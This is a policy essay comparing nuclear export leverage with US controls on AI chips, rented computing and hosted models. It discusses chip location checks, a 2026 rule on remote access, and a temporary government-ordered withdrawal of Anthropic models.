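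Models are much easier to replace. In September 2025, months after the UAE signed a major technology agreement with Trump, a state university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released a reasoning model called K2 Think. They built it on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. In January 2026 the university released a new version based on a model it had trained itself, so it no longer relied on a Chinese model, though it still needed foreign chips.

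A government can protect itself against losing access to an American model by keeping an open-weight model ready, without having to train its own. Suppose a tax office gets $1 million of value a month from a hosted American model, and an open-weight model would provide 80 per cent of that value. If the office loses access without warning and takes four months to install and test the replacement, it loses $4 million in those months and $200,000 in each month after that, or $5.6 million in the first year. If it has already tested the replacement on its own chips, it loses only $2.4 million. Preparation takes some staff time and spare computing capacity, and it works no matter which country published the model.

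## Which nuclear sale terms have an equivalent for chips and models

American chip export rules already resemble some of the terms in a nuclear sale. They give the United States a say over where a chip goes next and, to a lesser extent, over who uses it. They provide for very little inspection of how buyers use the chips and never require buyers to return them. A supplier that rents out computing or hosts a model avoids much of this difficulty because it keeps the hardware.

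| Nuclear trade | Nearest AI equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Chips the buyer owns | Chips need no fuel from the supplier |
| Fuel deliveries | Rented computing and hosted models | The customer has no stockpile |
| Inspection | Location checks on chips | They don't show what a chip is doing |
| Consent to resale | Re-export licences | Chips are much easier to smuggle |
| Consent to reprocessing | None for training a model | Training needs no special plant |
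| Take-back of spent fuel | The owner keeps the rented chips | The customer can keep a model it trained on them |
| Published know-how | Open-weight models | The model works as soon as someone has enough chips |

### Checking where chips are

American officials can visit a foreign data centre if the host government helps, but inspections do little if the American government has reasons not to act. In June 2025 Commerce Department agents and Singaporean law enforcement checked Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to a government statement reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, but the American government did not blacklist the company for another 17 months. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with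 China.

Visits are also too slow and too few to keep track of millions of chips. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress favours a remote check based on signal speed. A trusted server sends a chip a short message, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres from the server, would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

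A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but officials would notice that it had not responded, much as an IAEA inspector notices a broken seal. To fake a response, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key from each chip, which Burga thinks only a government-backed group could do for thousands of chips. He says the most advanced chips already have the functions needed for the check.

Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had deployed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. When Nvidia first described its monitoring software a year earlier, installation was optional, and an operator planning to send chips to China would presumably not install it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for controlled chips. In mid-November 2026, ABC News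 listed chip tracking among the proposals still before the Senate.

Burga would reward sellers for including location checks. When he wrote, companies in many countries could each import chips equivalent to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. He proposed cutting the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. A smuggler with ten shell companies could then import the equivalent of 2,000 unprotected H100s a year instead of 17,000. The exemption was part of a January 2025 rule that the Commerce Department has since largely withdrawn, but the department could apply the same principle by offering faster licences for chips with location checks. The United States made a similar bargain with the UAE in 2009, when it required the Additional Protocol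 before it would license nuclear exports.

Location checks would cover only chips whose makers took part, so they resemble the early safeguards that applied to a supplied reactor but not to one the buyer had built. They also can't show who is using a chip over a network. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a Chinese military laboratory had rented it.

### Consent to resale and to use

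American export law continues to apply to a chip after its first sale. A Malaysian company that owns controlled chips needs American permission to send them to China, just as the buyer of an American reactor needs permission to transfer it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, used this power when it reopened H200 sales in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Chinese buyers could receive chips directly from the United States, but officials would normally refuse shipments from a third country.

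The January rule also requires the buyer to check its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. The exporter has to give the government a list of remote users located in, or controlled from, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. For a Chinese cloud company, that list could include nearly every customer. The rule also requires laboratory tests, but these only confirm how powerful the chips are.

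None of these terms requires a buyer to ask for the supplier's consent before training a model, which would be the nearest equivalent of asking for consent to reprocess spent fuel. Reprocessing requires a special plant that takes years to build, so the supplier can object long before the buyer has any plutonium. A training run uses the same chips as ordinary commercial work and may be over in a few months. The trained model is a file the developer can copy in hours, so an objection after the run has very little effect.

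A supplier could still demand consent for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips linked together. Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, made a similar proposal that data centres turn away Chinese customers trying to train a leading model. To enforce a consent rule, the owner of the chips would need to see enough of a customer's work to recognise a training run, which many customers would resist.

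Consent rights over chips also have a weaker legal basis. In a 123 agreement, the buyer's government accepts obligations that can outlast the agreement. The terms for chips are mostly American regulations, which Washington can change without buyers' consent. BIS announced in July 2026 that it was easing its controls on the UAE, and four months later the Commerce Department imposed new ones on Brazil and Singapore. This flexibility is convenient for American officials, but it gives buyers less reason to rely on American supply or to feel bound by terms they never agreed to.

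### What a tenant can keep

A country that owns American chips can keep using them if American supply stops, much as India could run the CIRUS research reactor on its own uranium. Renting computing is closer to India's position with the Tarapur power plant, which needed American fuel, except that a renter has no stockpile to use when supply stops.

The weakness of renting is that the chips stay with their owner, but a company that trains a model on them can usually take the finished file away. This is like a nuclear supplier taking back a reactor but letting the customer keep the plutonium made in it. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

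Rented chips give the supplier more lasting leverage over inference. A company that uses them to answer its customers' requests needs them again the next day, because it can't store up answers to questions nobody has asked yet. A supplier that wanted to keep this leverage without giving away much capability would let Chinese customers rent chips for inference but prevent them from training advanced models. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested this combination for data centres in the Gulf.

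A supplier keeps even more control when it hosts the model, because it holds both the chips and the model file. It can also see users' requests and close the account of anyone who misuses the model. IAEA inspectors have no comparable view of what happens inside a reactor between visits. Users can still copy some of the model's capability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

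Like published nuclear know-how, open-weight models can't be taken back, but they are useful much sooner. Iraq had trained scientists and still failed to make enough material for a bomb after a decade of trying. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model on the day it comes out.

Engineers could make a sold chip depend on its supplier too. Burga's list of mechanisms includes a licence stored on the chip that must be renewed regularly to keep the chip running at full speed. In the earlier example, a buyer with chips of mixed ages lost 10.8*v* when deliveries stopped for 36 months. If every chip needed a new licence every three months and shut down without one, the buyer would lose at least 33*v* from the same cut-off, because the whole fleet would stop within the first three months.

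This would give a chip supplier as much leverage as a fuel supplier has, but buyers would know it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about a possible hidden switch in its H20 chip. Burga opposes using such features to justify sales to China or Russia, since a determined state might disable them. He also expects some would take years to develop. The features seem better suited to sales to friendly countries, which have less reason to remove them and which the United States has less reason to threaten.

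### The November rule on rented chips

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, however, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips even to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, a requirement BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips.

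The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would give BIS direct authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Without waiting for the Senate, BIS used its existing power over chip exports to restrict what data centres could do with the chips.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

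- **Chinese customers.** An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 total processing performance to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.
- **Linked sites.** Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips among them.
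- **Later changes.** The rule also covers chips that an owner first uses for other customers and later transfers to this use.
- **Existing services.** Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter reports the shipment.

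An H200 scores 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 H200s (95 eight-chip servers), 222 B300s or 86 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If training a leading model took 100,000 H200s three months, 757 of them would need about 33 years. They could still run a finished model for many users. A Chinese company could also rent a small number of chips at each of several unconnected data centres. That might be enough for a lot of inference, but large training runs need fast links between the chips.

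BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule itself also mentions the training of advanced models. The rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. For the five additional countries, the government cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

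The rule ends much of the rented access that would have given the United States continuing leverage over Chinese companies. Threatening to end ByteDance's and Alibaba's rentals in Malaysia would have affected their daily business, unlike threatening to stop selling them chips. A licence requirement isn't a complete ban, so officials could in theory approve some rentals in return for concessions. But the government presented the rule as closing a loophole. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed it, saying that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

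This choice makes sense if the main danger is that Chinese companies will train better models and keep them. It makes less sense for inference, because the limit depends on the amount of computing rather than its use, and so also blocks large services that run finished models. The United States would have had leverage over those services while giving up fairly little.

The rule uses supplier leverage against the data centres. The United States can't switch off the chips that a Malaysian operator with Chinese customers already has, but it can refuse to license more. An operator that plans to expand will probably drop those customers or apply for a licence, while one that built its business around Chinese tenants has less to lose. The number of operators that complied should be clear by March 2027, and would help show whether the threat to withhold future chips can change how buyers use the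 ones they own.

American cloud companies may gain from the change, because they can send chips to the five countries without a licence. More customers in South-East Asia and Brazil could rent from American owners, who can end the service. The United States may therefore be giving up leverage over Chinese tenants and gaining some over tenants in other countries.

The rule applies when chips cross a border or change hands abroad, so it also appears not to cover Chinese customers who rent chips inside the United States. Those customers would be the easiest to cut off. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict their access too.

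### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it offered as a hosted service, and they did not return until 1 July. An executive order in June had asked developers to give the government early access to their best models voluntarily, and it expressly stated that it did not create a licensing system. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, concludes that such a system now exists in practice.

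The episode shows how quickly a government can cut off a hosted model. South Korea and Taiwan had months or years to respond to threats over nuclear supply. The order to Anthropic set no conditions for its foreign customers to meet, so they could do nothing to end the interruption. They learned that the service could stop, but had no reason to think that behaving better would keep it running.

For most customers, the direct cost was probably modest. The tax office in the earlier example, which gets $1 million of value a month from a hosted model, would have lost about $630,000 in 19 days without a reserve model, because it could not have installed a replacement in time. With a tested open-weight model in reserve that provided 80 per cent of the value, it would have lost about $130,000.

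The effect on trust may matter more. The 1974 halt in American enrichment orders encouraged foreign utilities to look for other suppliers, although nobody meant it as a threat. Losing two AI models for 19 days is a much weaker shock, because the enrichment halt lasted almost four years and affected reactors that would run for decades. But an AI model is far easier to replace than an enrichment plant, so it takes a smaller shock to make switching worthwhile for a customer.

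Buying from a second American company gives a customer limited protection. OpenAI restricted the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request, so a customer who had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still have depended on the government's decisions. To be protected from those decisions, a customer needs an open-weight model or a foreign developer.

Anthropic's sales would be a poor measure of how foreign customers reacted. A bank that prepares a backup model may still use Anthropic's every day, just as European utilities kept buying American enrichment while they signed contracts with Urenco. Better evidence would be whether foreign governments now require a tested substitute, or whether new contracts compensate customers for government-ordered interruptions. Many governments already wanted sovereign AI before June, so a later rise in spending on it would not by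 itself show that the withdrawal caused it.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

People often draw on nuclear history for ideas about governing AI, though many think it is the wrong source. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it. These works repeatedly mention the same differences: AI is mostly software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and countries do not agree on its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it can show which policies won't work for AI. For example, chips have no equivalent of take-back, which is a reason not to expect much control after a sale.

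AI has no counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

A supplier can have leverage without a treaty. The United States leased fuel to Turkey under its own conditions in 1955, fifteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Chip exports are at a similar stage now, with one main supplier setting terms for each buyer. The comparison is not very reassuring, because in the same period Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor to India under a promise that neither side had defined.

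O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace", modelled on Atoms for Peace, suggests that countries form a club whose members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to non-members. Hatz notes the objection that such clubs could deepen the divide between countries with the technology and those without it. Developing countries raised much the same complaint about the fuel bank.

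A more serious problem is that governments have not agreed which uses of AI to forbid. IAEA inspectors look for missing plutonium because almost every government has promised not to make a bomb with it. An inspector in an AI data centre would not know what to look for. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and those who attack it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology and is not itself a weapon.

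Governments can avoid part of this problem by restricting what is easier to observe, such as the number of chips a customer uses or the size of a training run. Hatz reports Baker's view that verifying an AI agreement might be no harder than the nuclear verification governments have already managed, if inspectors concentrate on chips and develop their methods in advance. Nuclear rules also contain somewhat arbitrary limits, such as the one at 20 per cent enrichment, but everyone knows that limit is meant to prevent nuclear weapons. A limit of 12,000,000 total processing performance has no such agreed purpose, and China has no reason to see it as anything but an American attempt to stay ahead.

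Few countries can make advanced AI chips, just as few have the plants to produce bomb material, even though uranium is common and any power reactor makes plutonium. This weakens AI Frontiers' further objection that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Huawei's expected output of computing power in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so buyers now have fewer alternatives to American chips than they had to American enrichment by the late 1970s. The American share of the enrichment market shrank, and AI Frontiers is right that this lead is temporary too and that export controls only buy time.

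The better version of this objection is that chip controls lose some of their effect even if no chip is ever smuggled. Developers can copy a trained model without limit, which no country can do with plutonium. Better training methods also let developers do more with the same chips every year.

AI's value also rises gradually with its performance, whereas even one crude bomb can transform a country's position, as AI Frontiers points out. This makes it harder to decide what to demand from a buyer. The United States could ask South Korea to cancel one reprocessing plant and then check whether it had. Cancelling any single AI project would not have the same effect, and a vague demand to develop AI more slowly would be almost impossible to check.

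Chips also become outdated much faster than reactors. The Saudi nuclear agreement is for 30 years, while an AI chip lasts three to five years. One advantage for the supplier is that the buyer soon comes back for more chips and may have to accept new terms, such as location checks, on its next order. In 1978, by contrast, the United States imposed new terms on reactor owners in the middle of contracts they had expected to last for decades.

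But rules for chips also become outdated. The January 2026 rule allows sales to China only of chips that score below 21,000, and Rubin, released before the end of that year, scores about 140,000. Officials will have to keep deciding whether to raise such limits, and each decision will give sellers and buyers another chance to press for looser terms. International agreements take even longer to change. More than 16 years passed between Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry into force, and at its present pace Nvidia would release about 16 generations of chips in that time.
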